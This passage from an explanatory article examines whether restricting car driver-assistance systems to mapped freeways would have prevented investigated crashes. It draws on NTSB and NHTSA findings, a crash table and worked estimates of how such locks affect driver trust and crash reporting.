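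A driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop from 116 km/h, a distance the car covers in three seconds at that speed. The warning therefore left even a quick driver little or no margin. A map lock would permit driver assistance on an expressway, and only up-to-date information about the closure could have excluded this one.

In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers to test driver-assistance systems thoroughly, define their functional limits clearly and stop exaggerating what they could do. That September, Xiaomi recalled almost 117,000 SU7s to update their software, and the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. The standard includes checks on the driver's hands and eyes and is planned to take effect in 2027.

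### What a lock on the road type changes

Listing the investigated crashes by road shows what such a lock can do. The table also includes a January 2018 crash in Culver City, California, described in the BBC's *Tesla Autopilot design 'led to' crash*. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, and nobody was hurt.

| Crash | Road | Would a freeway-only lock have blocked the feature? |
|---|---|---|
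| Williston | Divided highway with junctions | Yes |
| Culver City | Freeway | No |
| Mountain View | Freeway | No |
| Delray Beach | Divided highway with junctions and driveways | Yes |
| San Antonio | Freeway | No, Ford had approved it |
| Philadelphia | Freeway with roadworks | No, Ford had approved it |
| Anhui | Expressway closed for roadworks | No |

The Williston and Delray Beach drivers might have crashed even if Autosteer had been unavailable, since a lorry pulled out in front of each driver, but a driver who has to steer is more likely to be looking ahead.

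A lock may also make drivers trust the feature more on the roads where it does work. Suppose 1,000 drivers each use a system for 8,000 freeway miles and 2,000 miles on other roads a year, and that it crashes once per 10 million miles on freeways and five times per 10 million elsewhere. Together they would have 1.8 crashes a year. If a lock makes them drive the other roads themselves, at two crashes per 10 million miles, the total falls to 1.2. But if the lock also makes them trust the system more on freeways, and their crash rate there rises by 75 per cent as a result, the total returns to 1.8.

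No published study seems to compare crash rates per mile for locked and unlocked systems, so nobody knows how large the effect on trust is. The nearest evidence is an IIHS survey of owners of three makes. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, according to the NTSB, and those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. The highest figure was for General Motors' Super Cruise, which works only on mapped roads but also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Hands-free driving may explain the result better than the restriction to mapped roads does.

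The other objection is that a lock withdraws help at the boundary, perhaps without the driver noticing. This can be dangerous. Of the 111 Tesla crashes that followed an accidental cancellation of Autosteer, NHTSA studied 55 in detail, and in 43 of those the car crashed less than five seconds after the steering assistance ended. But a car can anticipate the end of a mapped road much more easily than a driver's accidental nudge of the wheel. At 70 mph, it can give ten seconds' notice by starting its warning about 310 metres before the boundary, and it can keep steering until the driver responds. On balance, a lock is worth having, provided that the maker also checks the driver's attention and does not approve roads at speeds the system cannot handle.

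### Causes and frequencies

For a single crash, investigators can use data recorders and cameras to establish whether the system was on, how fast the car was going, where the driver was looking and whether anyone braked. By combining this evidence with the maker's design documents, they can prove that the car allowed use outside its domain. Whether blocking such use would have prevented the crash is a matter of judgement, and both of the Florida reports name a lorry driver's mistake as part of the cause.

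Even the facts of a single crash can be hard to obtain. Ford's main BlueCruise recorder failed to capture the San Antonio crash, and the company learned of it two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have determined that BlueCruise was on in either car.

Investigations are far less useful for estimating how often such crashes happen. The NTSB chooses which crashes to investigate, so the two "yes" answers in the table do not mean that a lock would prevent two crashes in seven. Counts of reported crashes are also unreliable. Tesla mostly receives automatic crash data only when an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes that US police record, according to NHTSA. Most of its competitors rely mainly on customer reports. If two makers each had 1,000 crashes, and one learned of 180 and the other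 of 30, the first would look six times as dangerous.

Ford could provide a fairer comparison, because the same cars have a hands-free mode locked to freeways and another mode with almost no restrictions. It would need to publish miles and crashes for each mode by type of road. Otherwise, the hands-free mode would look safer because freeways are safer. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report the miles their cars drive with such systems on. The NTSB closed that recommendation in March 2026 and classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable.
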